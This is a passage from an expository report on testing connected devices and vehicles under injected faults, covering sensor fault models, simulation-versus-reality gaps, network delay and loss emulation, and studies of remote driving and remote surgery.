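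Some laboratory tests need only ordinary equipment. Aly, Saad and Mamun (2025), in *Thoth*, connected a smartwatch by Bluetooth to a laptop, which acted as the gateway and passed heart rate and movement data to a cloud service. The watch, the laptop and the cloud were all real. The researchers ran eight test cases ten times each. One covered normal operation, one covered battery use, and the other six each introduced a fault:

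| Injected fault | Average time to detect it | Average time to recover or respond | Readings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway loses its Wi-Fi connection | 48.6 s | 0.8 s | Not given |
| Cloud service stops | 40.7 s | 40.8 s to switch to a backup | Not given |
| Bluetooth link drops | Not given separately | 42.2 s without a connection | 9.8 |
| Watch sends no data | 3.9 s | 2.6 s | 1 |
| Watch sends a wrong heart rate | 2.5 s | 2.6 s | 1 |
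| Someone tries to log in without permission | 0.04 s | 1.5 s | Not given |

The detection times differ mainly because the software checks each heart rate on arrival but treats the gateway or cloud as broken only after a period of silence. A shorter wait would speed up the warning but cause more false alarms. For the cloud failure, both times probably start at the moment of the fault, so adding them would count the wait twice.

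These times come from one watch, one laptop and recovery routines that belong to the test framework, not a product on sale. The wrong heart rate was also easy to detect, since the paper's example is a reading above 200 beats per minute. A constant offset like the one that affected the wrist-worn device in the first section might pass the same check. In normal operation, with no fault injected, only 81% of transmissions succeeded, and Aly and colleagues list an unexplained cloud upload success rate of 0.25%. This baseline makes it hard to tell how much of the data loss in the other cases came from the injected faults.

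### Test tracks, mock homes and field trials

A mock home lets the team test the device in a real building. If the team holds the living-room temperature reading constant there, a hallway beside a draughty door may cool much faster than the living room. A single-zone heat balance can't represent this because it gives the whole house one temperature. The team can repeatedly have an actor sit still for two hours to fool the motion sensor, but it can't produce low winter sun on the same afternoon.

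Test tracks do a similar job for cars, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians, and engineers can safely delay a remote driver's video there. They can also combine a track with simulation. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track while a computer supplies some or all of what its sensors would detect. In mixed reality, the car uses its real camera and the computer adds virtual obstacles to the picture, so hitting a virtual pedestrian hurts no one.

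Residents go about their normal lives in a field trial. The month-long trial by Mulayim and colleagues revealed discomfort that energy savings alone would not have shown. But injecting faults in an occupied home requires a safeguard, such as an independent thermostat that takes over at 18 °C. If it takes over, the testers learn that the controller let the temperature fall to 18 °C, but not how much colder the home would have become or when the controller would have recovered.

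### How far simulation and reality disagree

Simulator tests miss failures and give false confidence when the simulated conditions are milder than real ones. Overly harsh conditions produce false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults the product doesn't have. Teams compare the simulator with real measurements to find out where it is too mild or too harsh.

For the heating controller, the team can start by switching off the boiler in a real house. If the temperature falls from 20 to 17 °C in eight hours while it is 0 °C outside, the heat balance gives an *RC* of about 49 hours. The team should then test this value by predicting temperatures on other nights, because a model will usually match the data used to tune it. A value from a calm night may be too high for a windy one, when draughts carry heat away faster.

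In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) checked a simulator of a small model car by giving the real and simulated cars identical commands. In left turns, the real car followed a circle with a radius of 1.79 metres, while the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. In right turns, the difference was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that the simulator's settings came from right turns. The simulated car also travelled 30.3% too far in a straight line, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average speed the study lists for it.

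The researchers then ran the same drives in simulation, in mixed reality and on real indoor tracks. One driving system was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other used fixed rules to find obstacles with a depth sensor, then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Driving system | Course | Failures on the real track | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
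|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | Obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | Unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor and rules | Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor and rules | Obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
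| Depth sensor and rules | Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation matched the real tests only where no failures occurred. It recorded five failures, all false alarms, and missed all seven real ones. Mixed reality recorded the same number of failures as the real tests in every row.

To find the cause of the failures at the bend, the researchers gave the rule-based system the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both on the track and in simulation, so the failures on the track came from sensing the obstacles, not from steering. This fits the view of participants in *In the Driver's Seat* that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. They found lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour especially costly or difficult to reproduce.

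The size of the disagreement may not carry over to full-size cars. There were few runs, the tracks were simple, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say their simulator's unrealistic graphics may have widened the gap. In every test, a workstation ran the driving software and communicated with the physical car over a dedicated wireless network with no observed packet loss. The comparison therefore did not test the effects of a slow on-board computer or a poor connection.

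Few studies compare simulation with reality across several types of measure. In the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 94% of the 235 studies reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A simulation that closely matches reality in one group may not match it in another. For example, a heating simulator might predict the indoor temperature to within half a degree but assume that its motion sensor always detects a person in an armchair, when a real sensor can miss someone sitting still.

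## Faulty sensor data: fault types, injection and measured effects

To test the heating controller with a faulty sensor, a team needs an exact description of each fault, a place in the device to inject it, and some idea of how often it happens in real use.

### Fault types

Each fault can be written as a formula that turns the true signal *x*(*t*) into the reading *y*(*t*) that the device receives:

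| Fault | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | $y(t) = x(t) + b$ | A room at 17 °C reads 20 °C |
| Drift | $y(t) = x(t) + r\,(t - t_0)$ from $t_0$ on | The error grows by 0.5 °C a month |
| Wrong gain | $y(t) = a\,x(t)$ | With *a* = 1.1, 10 °C reads 11 and 20 °C reads 22 |
| Stuck value | $y(t) = s$ | 22 °C, whatever the room does |
| Spike | $y(t) = x(t) + h$ at $t_0$ only | A single reading of 60 °C |
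| Added noise | $y(t) = x(t) + \varepsilon(t)$ | Readings scatter by a degree around the truth |
| Missing data | no $y(t)$ from $t_0$ to $t_1$ | A flat battery leaves a gap overnight |
| Late timestamp | $y(t) = x(t - d)$ | The value labelled 18:00 dates from 17:45 |
| Misaligned sensor | $y(t) = R\,x(t)$ | A camera turned by one degree places a car 50 metres ahead almost 90 centimetres to one side |

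In the last row, *x*(*t*) is a position instead of a single number, and *R* rotates it by the angle of the misalignment.

*Tureis* (2026), a study of sensors in smart homes, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it reporting wrong values. A shutdown is usually easier to detect because the device can check for missing readings, whereas wrong values still arrive on time and in the right format.

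Researchers don't use fault names consistently. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) defines eight standard faults for testing prediction models, and its "drift" adds a constant, which is an offset in the table above. A team that compares its drift results with that benchmark has to compare the formulas first. The benchmark also draws on the aerospace literature for constant errors of 1.2 to 60% of a sensor's nominal value. For a room at 20 °C, that is an error of 0.24 to 12 °C, so the size of the fault matters as much as its type.

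The heating controller's preprocessing rejects readings below 5 °C or above 35 °C. If the living-room sensor always reads 3 °C too high, its readings pass this check whenever the room is between 2 and 32 °C, which covers almost any occupied house. A controller that relies on this sensor to hold the room at 20 °C will keep it at 17 °C all winter, below the 18 °C limit. Preprocessing discards a spike of 60 °C, but the spike would do little harm even if it passed, because the next correct reading arrives a minute later.

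### How often sensors fail in use

In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan searched recordings from four real sensor networks for spikes, bursts of noise and readings stuck at an abnormal value. These faults affected less than 0.01% of the readings in a six-month recording and close to 20% in a three-month recording. For a thermometer that reports once a minute, the lower rate would mean at most 53 bad readings a year, and the higher rate would mean about 73 days' worth.

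The share can be high even when new faults are infrequent, because a fault that nobody notices can corrupt readings for weeks. In one of the datasets, spikes often occurred only about once in two days, and bursts of noise were rarer still. A test plan based only on the number of faults would contain many spikes and few long faults, although the long ones spoil most of the data.

The recordings did not include the true values, and the detection methods missed some faults and raised false alarms. Sharma and colleagues also did not count calibration errors such as a steady offset. A thermometer with an offset still shows warm days and cool nights, so its readings look normal. These figures therefore omit the fault that most easily passes the heating controller's range check.

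In a newer example, *LoRIS* (2026) describes a wireless sensor network that monitors the sustainability of hotels. Somebody accidentally unplugged a gateway, the box that relays the readings, which cut off 235 sensors from 12 January to 15 March 2026. Guests also removed sensors from their rooms, and some threw them away or took them home. A few records had impossible dates, such as 2105 instead of 2025. The gateway outage lasted 62 days, whereas the heating scenario in the second section allowed broadband outages of at most 24 hours. A team that knew of the hotel case might raise that limit.

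### Where to inject a fault

Testers can introduce the same fault at several points between the room and the model, and each choice leaves a different part of the device untested:

| Injection point | Example for the heating controller | What the test skips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sensor | Warm it with a lamp or cover it with dust | Little, but the size of the fault is hard to set and repeat |
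| Electrical signal | Put a fixed resistor in place of the sensing element | Dirt, sunlight and ageing of the sensing element |
| Message between programs | Overwrite the temperature before the model receives it | Also the wiring, the conversion to a number and perhaps preprocessing |
| Stored dataset | Edit a recording of past temperatures | Also the device's timing and the response of the house |

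In *Sensing the Unknowns*, Attarha and Förster created faults in real sensors. They heated a carbon dioxide sensor to speed up its ageing and let soil and debris build up on a combined temperature and humidity sensor over four days. They also recorded data from healthy sensors for comparison. This kind of test captures a fault's effects without a model of them, but it takes days, may ruin the sensor and rarely produces exactly the same fault twice.

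An electrical fault is easier to repeat. Many thermometers contain a thermistor, a component whose resistance falls as it warms. A common type has a resistance of about 11.4 kilohms at 22 °C, so a fixed resistor of that value in its place holds the reading at about 22 °C. The device still measures the voltage and converts it to a temperature, so the test can reveal a mistake in either step.

When a team injects faults into messages between programs, the injection point determines what the test covers. Injecting the 60 °C spike before preprocessing tests the range check as well as the model. If the team injects it afterwards, the model receives a value that preprocessing would have removed in the finished product, so any resulting failure may be a false alarm.

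Editing a dataset requires the fewest resources of any method and allows thousands of tests but, as with any replay, the team can't see how cold the house becomes.

### Dropped camera frames on a driving rig

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ask whether a language model can write fault tests for a driverless car. They compare the model's tests with results from a hardware-in-the-loop rig that Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) presented in *ADDT*.

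On the rig, a workstation simulates the road and sends camera images over a cable to an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer used in robots. The Jetson runs the driving software and returns steering and speed commands. It processes ten images per second from each of three or six cameras, depending on their resolution, and issues commands 100 times per second. The rig creates a dropped frame by delaying an image's timestamp beyond what the perception software tolerates. It can also shift a camera's recorded position and angle, or flip bits in the processor during calculations.

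There are two driving systems. The modular one has separate programs for detecting surroundings, planning a path and controlling the car. The end-to-end one is a single neural network that turns the front camera's image directly into a steering command. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car completed its task, first on the rig and then in the tests that the language model wrote:

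| System and task | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, sharp turn | 100 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 98.6 | 96.3 / 94.8 | 88.8 / 86.2 |
| Modular, following a car | 99.6 / 97.9 | 99.6 / 96.1 | 97.9 / 95.9 | 94.2 / 92.4 |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1 / 94.8 | 87.5 / 85.3 | 73.8 / 71.7 | 54.6 / 62.3 |
| End-to-end, lane following | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.4 | 94.2 / 95.3 | 90.3 / 88.5 |
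| End-to-end, sharp turn | 98.4 / 99.2 | 98.4 / 98.1 | 92.6 / 91.9 | 84.6 / 82.6 |

On the rig, overtaking fails in 3% of runs when 1% of frames are missing and in 45% when 10% are missing. Yuan and Kurdahi explain that manoeuvres with a lot of interaction depend more on a consistent sequence of images. To overtake, a car must judge other vehicles' speeds and choose when to change lanes. When it follows another car in the same lane, the images change slowly, so an old frame is still fairly accurate.

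Gaps also get longer as more frames go missing. If a camera running at ten frames per second has an independent 1% chance of dropping each frame, it loses two in a row about once every 17 minutes. At 10%, this happens about once every ten seconds, a hundred times as often. Real faults may drop frames in bursts, which can cause long gaps even when the average drop rate is low.

Yuan and Kurdahi generated the tests by giving a language model an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, including its type, severity and starting time. The model returned a program for the simulator to run. At first, 68% of the programs for the modular system compiled and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. The researchers then corrected the programs for 600 combinations of scenario and fault, using feedback from the rig and comparisons with hand-made tests, and trained the model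 on them. On 200 new combinations, 96% of the programs compiled and 93% of those ran, so about 89% were usable.

A second AI model compared videos of the generated and hand-made tests. The agreement score rose from 0.45 to 0.89 for the modular system. But the same scoring method also guided the corrections, so the score is not an independent check of whether the tests are realistic.

Overtaking suffers most in both the generated tests and the rig tests. In the worst condition tested, with 10% of frames missing, it fails in 38% of runs in the generated tests but 45% on the rig, so a team relying on the generated tests would overestimate its safety. Chance could explain part of the gap. The rig's percentages for the modular system are all consistent with 240 runs per condition, which would give the 45% a margin of error of about six points either way.

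In following another car, the generated tests instead overstate the failure rate. With 2% of frames missing, they fail in about 4% of runs, compared with 0.4% on the rig. This may be because the researchers revised training examples in which the fault had no visible effect on safety, sometimes by making the fault more severe. Yuan and Kurdahi say they wanted to reproduce the relative weaknesses, not identical success rates. The tests are therefore better suited to finding weak manoeuvres than to estimating how often a car will fail.

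In the bit-flip tests, by contrast, errors in the control program did the most damage, followed by errors in planning and then perception. A wrong control command reaches the steering or brakes directly, whereas the next image can correct a perception error.

Yuan and Kurdahi also report that their method prepares tests 72 times faster, an estimate that assumes 12 hours to prepare each type of fault by hand and 10 minutes with the language model. The tests take just as long to run. For 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, the estimated total falls from 440 hours to 203, which is 2.2 times faster. With 10,000 runs, the same assumptions give a saving of only about 11%. The estimate also leaves out the work of preparing the 600 training examples.

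### Generated images and perception errors

Language models can also suggest faults to apply to images. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) uses 796 photographs from a small wheeled robot. A language model wrote about 10,000 descriptions of faults, such as rain on the lens or a failing camera. An image generator altered the photographs to match, producing a dataset of about 350,000 images. The researchers tested a neural network they had trained on normal photographs to locate the centre of the lane.

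The reported typical error rose by up to 99%, from 0.105 to 0.209 on a normalised scale. The worst result came from a set labelled "slight fog", so the label was a poor guide to how harmful the fault would be.

The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with the small drop in the network's R² (the share of the variation in lane position that its predictions explain), from about 0.85 to 0.755. If the error had doubled on the same images, R² would have dropped to about 0.4. So the normal and altered images must differ in some other way, or the researchers calculated the two errors differently. Either could make the effect of the faults look larger than it was.

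An automatic check removed altered images that did not match their description, but the generator may still have moved lane markings in the remaining images. A correct prediction would then count as an error. Pasandideh and Rettberg have not yet compared their faults with randomly generated ones, so the benefit of using a language model is unknown.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) change the list of surrounding vehicles that the perception software passes to the control software, and leave the images unaltered. For example, a car may disappear from the list, a nonexistent one may appear, or all positions may arrive late. The control software receives the same wrong list whether the cause is a dirty lens, a software bug or an overloaded processor.

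In one simulation study, a car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars had right of way. Of 18,356 runs, 9,661 were set up to inject an error. Without an error, about 1% of runs ended in a collision. Hiding a car or creating a blind region each raised the odds of a collision about fivefold. Wrong viewing angles raised them 2.5-fold, nonexistent cars 2.2-fold and late information 1.8-fold. Wrong distances had no clear effect on collisions.

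The effect of an error depended on its direction, its size and which car it concerned. Turning the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, but turning them to the left had no clear effect at any angle tested. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while one of 0.29 seconds made no clear difference. Errors about the third car cut the odds to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout and traffic of this junction. A team that tests a misaligned camera in only one direction, or at only one junction, could easily conclude that the fault is harmless.

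The study also reports that injected errors cut the closest distance to another car from 8.6 to 7.0 metres, but this result is less convincing. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once per run whether to inject the error. At a probability of 1%, nearly all of those runs would have had no error, yet the average distance across all the 1% runs fell by 1.62 metres, almost as much as the 1.77 metres at 50%. Something other than the injected errors may have differed between the runs with the injection module on and off. The odds of a collision do increase with the injection probability, with no clear change at 1% and 5% but a more than eightfold rise at 50%.

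This method is easy to use with different cars because it ignores the cause, but a maker can't use it to estimate how often a dirty lens will hide a vehicle. The device may also need to know the cause. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, explains that a drop in a model's confidence can come from a noisy sensor, unfamiliar data, malicious software or an overheating chip. Switching to a spare sensor would help if the sensor were noisy, but not if the chip were overheating.

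### Plausibility checks

Many devices check readings before the model uses them, but narrowing the limits of a range check does little to catch a 3 °C offset. Limits of 15 and 25 °C would still accept a false reading of 20 °C, and they would reject correct readings in a house that had cooled to 12 °C during a holiday.

A rate-of-change check limits how far a reading may move between two samples. With a limit of 1 °C per minute, the check catches a spike from 20 to 30 °C, which would pass the original range check. It misses a drift of 0.5 °C a month, an offset present since installation, and a reading that sticks at its current value.

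The effect of a sudden offset depends on which earlier reading the software uses for comparison. When the reading jumps from 20 to 23 °C and stays there, the check rejects the first bad value. If the software compares each reading with the one just before it, it accepts every bad reading after that. If it compares each reading with the last one it accepted, it keeps rejecting the bad values, but it can also reject good readings for a long time after a blast of cold air lowers the actual temperature by 2 °C. Testers need to hold the offset for several samples to distinguish the two designs, and they also need to test a real temperature drop.

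Sharma and colleagues detect stuck readings with a rule that flags a sensor when its values do not vary at all over a chosen period. On the January night in the first section, the house initially cools by about 0.44 °C an hour, so a thermometer that reports tenths of a degree should change about every 14 minutes. Two hours without a change would be suspicious. But if a software update made the sensor round to whole degrees, a healthy reading could stay the same for more than two hours and cause a false alarm. The rule would also miss a stuck sensor with a little electrical noise, because its readings would still vary slightly.

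The heating controller performs a cross-sensor check by comparing its living-room and hallway readings. If both rooms are at 17 °C, the offset makes the readings differ by 3 °C, which a 2 °C threshold would detect but a 4 °C threshold would miss. Identifying the faulty sensor requires more information, such as a third sensor's reading or a prediction from the heat balance.

This check cannot detect a fault that affects both sensors in the same way. If both read 3 °C too high, their difference is zero. This could happen if the factory calibrated them against the same faulty thermometer, or if they share a power supply that has become too weak. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* recounts a case from *Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, by Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, in which a low battery affected every temperature sensor on one buoy, so adding another sensor on that battery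 would not have helped.

Sharma and colleagues found no correlation in time or location among the faults in their four datasets, so faults with a shared cause may be uncommon. They still need their own tests, because a team that corrupts one sensor at a time will never find the problems they cause. The team can lower the shared supply voltage on a hardware rig and watch both readings, or add the same offset to both in software. The heat balance offers some protection, since a house that seems 3 °C warmer than its heating could have made it is suspicious even when both sensors agree.

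Shared causes can also make a fault easier to identify. In the hotel network, one silent sensor among working neighbours suggested that a guest had removed it, while many silent sensors suggested a problem with the gateway or its connection.

### Injected and real faults

Injected faults are usually tidier than real ones. Attarha and Förster show humidity readings from an old, degraded sensor that no single formula in the table can describe. They argue that one cause, such as dirt or ageing, often produces several faults at once, and recommend combining offset, gain and noise:

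$$y(t) = a\,x(t) + b + \varepsilon(t)$$

Even this formula simplifies real faults, because it keeps *a* and *b* constant. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025), a study of drift and calibration in networked sensors, describes drift in the sensor itself as non-linear and unpredictable, whereas injected drift is usually a straight line. Weak batteries can also cause a mixture of faults. At a laboratory in Berkeley, low voltage made temperature sensors both noisy and stuck, according to Sharma and colleagues.

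The difference can change the result of a test. Suppose the heating controller warns when its two temperature readings have differed by more than 2 °C for an hour. It passes a test in which the living-room reading sticks at 22 °C all night. But a loose connection might let the correct reading through for one minute in every 50. If each correct reading resets the timer, the controller never warns, even though the living-room reading is wrong 98% of the time.

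Messy faults can also be easier to detect. The reading jumps each time the loose connection opens or closes, and a rate-of-change check may detect those jumps, which a steady offset doesn't produce. Tidy faults are therefore not always too easy to detect. The team also knows their exact size, so it can increase an offset in half-degree steps to find the point at which the house becomes too cold.

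A controller that fails with a simple offset of realistic size has a defect that needs fixing, even if real offsets are less regular, but passing the test shows much less about how it will cope with a corroded connector. Recordings from sensors that customers have returned can help test for such faults, especially if the team plays them into a rig where the simulated house still responds to the boiler. The team has to add the recorded error (the reading minus the true temperature) to the simulated temperature. Measuring that error requires a second, reliable thermometer beside the faulty one during the recording, which returned products rarely have.

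## Unstable networks: delay, loss and broken connections

The heating controller can also fail when both its thermometers work correctly. If the residents come home at 17:15 and the planner's new schedule doesn't arrive until midnight, the controller keeps the house at 18 °C all evening. Teams test for this with network emulation, which makes a good connection behave like a bad one.

### Types of network fault

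Devices send data in packets, small blocks that travel separately. On Linux, engineers often emulate a poor network with NetEm, an operating system feature that delays, drops or reorders packets as they leave a network port. The programs at both ends run unchanged, so the test also covers how they retry and when they stop.

| Fault | What happens to the packets | How NetEm imposes it |
|---|---|---|
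| Delay | Every packet arrives late by the same amount | Holds each packet for a set time, such as 150 ms |
| Jitter | The delay varies from packet to packet | Picks each packet's delay at random around an average |
| Packet loss | Some packets never arrive | Drops packets at random, one at a time or in bursts |
| Low bandwidth | Packets wait in a queue, and some are lost when it is full | Limits the number of bits sent per second |
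| Reordering | A later packet overtakes an earlier one | Sends some packets at once and delays the rest |
| Full outage | Nothing arrives in either direction | Drops every packet in both directions |
| One-way outage | Data still arrive in one direction | Drops every packet in the other direction |

NetEm acts on outgoing packets, so each direction needs its own setting. For the heating controller, the team can place a small Linux computer with two network ports between the controller and the home's router. NetEm on the port facing the router affects the temperature readings sent to the planner, and NetEm on the port facing the controller affects the schedules sent back.

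A setting for one fault can cause another. If packets leave a millisecond apart and their delays vary by 20 ms, many will arrive out of order, so a jitter test also tests reordering. A long delay can also cause loss, because NetEm by default holds only 1,000 packets at a time. A video stream of 3,000 packets per second with a 500 ms delay needs room for 1,500, so NetEm drops about a third of the stream even though the team set only a delay. Teams therefore need to measure the actual delay, loss and reordering on the emulated link.

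The effect of a lost packet depends on how the program sends its data. TCP, the protocol behind much web traffic, resends missing packets and holds back later data until they arrive. With a delay of 150 ms each way, a resent packet arrives at least 300 ms later than the original would have, so the program receives all its data, but after a pause. Live video often uses UDP, which does not resend lost packets, so the picture breaks up or freezes.

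### Independent and burst loss

The simplest way to emulate 2% loss is to drop each packet with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. On a real wireless link, losses tend to come in bursts, for example while a vehicle passes behind a building.

The Gilbert–Elliott model can reproduce bursts of packet loss. The link is in either a good or a bad state. At each packet, it moves from good to bad with probability *p* and from bad to good with probability *r*. In the simplest version, the link loses every packet in the bad state and none in the good state.

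Suppose that *p* is 0.004 and *r* is 0.2. Over a long time, the link must enter the bad state as often as it leaves it. If *b* is the share of packets that fall in the bad state, this means

$$(1-b)\,p = b\,r, \qquad b = \frac{p}{p+r} = \frac{0.004}{0.204} \approx 0.0196$$

The link therefore loses about 2% of packets, as in the independent case, but a burst lasts 1/*r* = 5 packets on average.

Burst loss produces long gaps far more often than independent loss does. With independent loss, the probability that the link loses a given packet and the next four is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 310 million. In the burst model, the link must be in the bad state for the first packet and stay there for the next four. The probability of this is 0.0196 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 125.

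Suppose a remotely driven car receives 20 commands per second, each in one packet, and brakes after five missing commands in a row. It would brake about every 31 seconds under the burst model, but about once in six months of continuous driving under independent loss. A team that tests only independent loss would almost certainly never see the car brake, and might approve a design that customers could not use.

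The model measures bursts in packets instead of seconds, which makes its settings easy to misuse. A burst of five packets lasts a quarter of a second at 20 packets per second, 5 ms at 1,000 packets per second, and more than an hour for a device that sends one packet every 15 minutes. The length of a real radio fade doesn't depend on how often the device transmits. To keep quarter-second bursts and 2% loss at 1,000 packets per second, the team has to lower *r* to 0.004 and *p* to about 0.00008.

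### A remotely driven car with delayed video

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, used NetEm to test how much delay a remotely controlled car can tolerate. A driving simulator sent camera images over Wi-Fi to a second computer, where a program found the lane markings and returned steering and speed commands. The program replaced a human driver so that differences in human reactions would not affect the results. The car drove at 30 km/h on three routes and on a section of each that needed a lot of steering. It drove each of these six courses five times under each of six delay conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

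Without any injected delay, the equipment delayed the video by about 62 ms and the commands by 8 to 10 ms. To measure these delays, the researchers synchronised the two computers' clocks and embedded the sending time in a small patch of each image. When they set NetEm to add 75, 150 and 225 ms, the measured video delay rose by 74, 149 and 225 ms, so the injection worked as intended.

In the table, the total delay between an image and the resulting command is the sum of the measured video and command delays. The last column gives the distance from the reference path that the car stayed within 95% of the time, counting only completed runs.

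| Added video delay | Added command delay | Total measured delay | Runs completed | Distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | about 70 ms | 30 of 30 | 2.3 m |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | about 145 ms | 28 of 30 | 2.7 m |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | about 220 ms | 15 of 30 | 3.9 m |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | about 295 ms | 11 of 30 | 9.3 m |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | about 295 ms | 9 of 30 | 4.6 m |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | about 395 ms | 3 of 30 | 13.2 m |

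In Khalil and Kwon's detailed results, completion fell most between 75 and 150 ms of added video delay, reaching 50% at 150 ms. The further drop at 225 ms, from 15 completed runs to 11, could easily be chance. Their summary instead describes a sharp collapse between 150 and 225 ms, from 100% to below 50%. With 150 and 225 ms added, the actual video delays were 211 and 287 ms. A maker who took 150 ms as the limit for the whole connection would therefore be stricter than the experiment supports, while ignoring the delay from the camera and video software would be too lenient.

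The car becomes unstable because the controller reacts to an old position. At 30 km/h, the car moves about 1.9 metres in 225 ms. Suppose an image shows the car to the left of the lane's centre, so the controller steers right. By the time an image shows the car in the centre, the car is already to the right of it and still moving further right. The correction to the left also comes too late, and the swings can grow until the car leaves the road.

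A simple equation shows why there is a limit. Let *e* be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, *k* the strength of the correction and *τ* the total delay:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-\tau)$$

Swings die out if *kτ* is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is more. With a made-up *k* of 5 per second, the limit is a delay of 314 ms, so the car would recover at 295 ms, but its swings would grow at 395 ms. Halving *k* doubles the limit, but the car then returns to the centre more slowly and may run wide in bends. A real car would become unstable at a shorter delay, because steering changes its direction first and its position later.

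In this equation, it makes no difference whether the video or the commands are late. The experiment fits this quite well. The two conditions with a total delay of about 295 ms had nearly the same number of completed runs, 11 and 9, even though one delayed only the video and the other delayed both.

Accuracy alone can mislead when comparing those two conditions, because it leaves out the runs that ended early, which were probably the least accurate. With both delays, the car appears to follow the path twice as accurately, with an error of 4.6 metres instead of 9.3. Khalil and Kwon point out this bias and recommend reporting completion and accuracy together.

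The results don't establish a general delay limit for remote driving. The controller used conventional image processing and fixed steering rules, so a learned model might tolerate more delay or less. The tests didn't include jitter, packet loss, traffic or higher speeds. Even without added delay, the controller had little margin for error, with a reported collision rate of 0.20, although all 30 runs count as completed.

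A different design can cope with much longer delays. Ding and Eskandarian (2026), in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, had a person drive a one-tenth-scale car over a 4G network. The car calculated a target path and speed from the driver's commands and followed them using its own measurements. A small neural network on the car corrected for disturbances such as wind and a sloping road, so the fast corrections did not have to cross the network.

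Ding and Eskandarian delayed commands by up to 500 ms, while return signals took about 300 ms. Under direct remote control, a wheel ended up as much as 15 centimetres over the lane border after a lane change, while the new system kept the wheels at least 20 centimetres inside it in every condition. These figures are averages of three trials with a small car moving at no more than 1.2 metres per second, so they are weak evidence of how a full-size car would perform on a motorway. The comparison still shows that a delay limit applies only to a particular combination of controller, speed and task. The researchers did not measure or control packet loss.

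### Remote surgery

In remote surgery, a surgeon at a console controls a robot that may be hundreds of kilometres away. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) tested how network quality affects this control, using a real console and a simulated robot. Fifteen engineering students each performed 12 trials of a standard training exercise, in which two robot arms pass six pegs from one to the other and place them on new poles.

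Their emulation tool intercepted the hand movements on the way to the robot. For packet loss, it used a version of the Gilbert–Elliott model with four states, in which very long bursts are more likely than in the simple version. For communication loss, it stopped all commands for a random period. The table gives the average time to move one peg, which was 22.1 seconds on a good connection:

| Fault | Mild | Medium | Severe |
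|---|---|---|---|
| Packet loss of 10, 30 or 50% | 24.4 s | 26.6 s | 36.2 s |
| Delay of 100, 300 or 500 ms | 27.1 s | 34.1 s | 47.9 s |
| Communication loss of 10, 30 or 50% | 28.9 s | 47.4 s | 64.3 s |

Severe packet loss and severe communication loss both removed about half the commands, but the participants took almost twice as long with communication loss. Communication loss caused interruptions of up to two seconds. The published settings suggest that packet loss typically came in bursts of only a few packets, or a few milliseconds at roughly 1,000 commands per second. A test report that gives only "50% loss" omits the length of the interruptions, which mattered most to the participants.

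Interruptions also caused more mistakes when they were short and frequent. At medium severity, with interruptions of up to one second, participants made 67 recoverable errors, such as collisions and dropped pegs, compared with 37 at the severe level. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictability of the short interruptions. They also observed that participants made small movements during an interruption to check whether the connection had returned.

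Delay and packet loss affected the exercise differently because each command described a change of position. A delayed command still moved the robot eventually, but a lost command left it short of where the operator intended, and the operator had to make up the difference. When participants ran out of room to move their hands, they could press a pedal to reposition their hands without moving the robot. They pressed it 9 times per trial on a good connection, 11 times with severe delay and 23 times with severe packet loss.

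The share of pegs that reached the right pole varied little across network conditions and followed no clear pattern. It was 100% with mild communication loss and 92.2% with medium or severe delay. It was 93.2% with 10% packet loss but 95.5% with 50%, partly because one participant dropped three pegs at 10%. People can compensate for a poor connection by slowing down, so a test that recorded only success rates would miss most of the effect.

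The study has two important limitations. The participants were not surgeons, and they moved rigid pegs instead of soft tissue. The tool also degraded only the commands, so the participants always saw a clear picture without delay.

### A robot that steers a wire through arteries

In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026) degraded the camera image as well. Their robot pushes and turns a thin wire through blood vessels, a step in removing the clot that causes a stroke. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students steered the wire through a transparent model of the arteries while watching the camera image. They made 480 attempts over 15 emulated networks, with a limit of 150 seconds per attempt.

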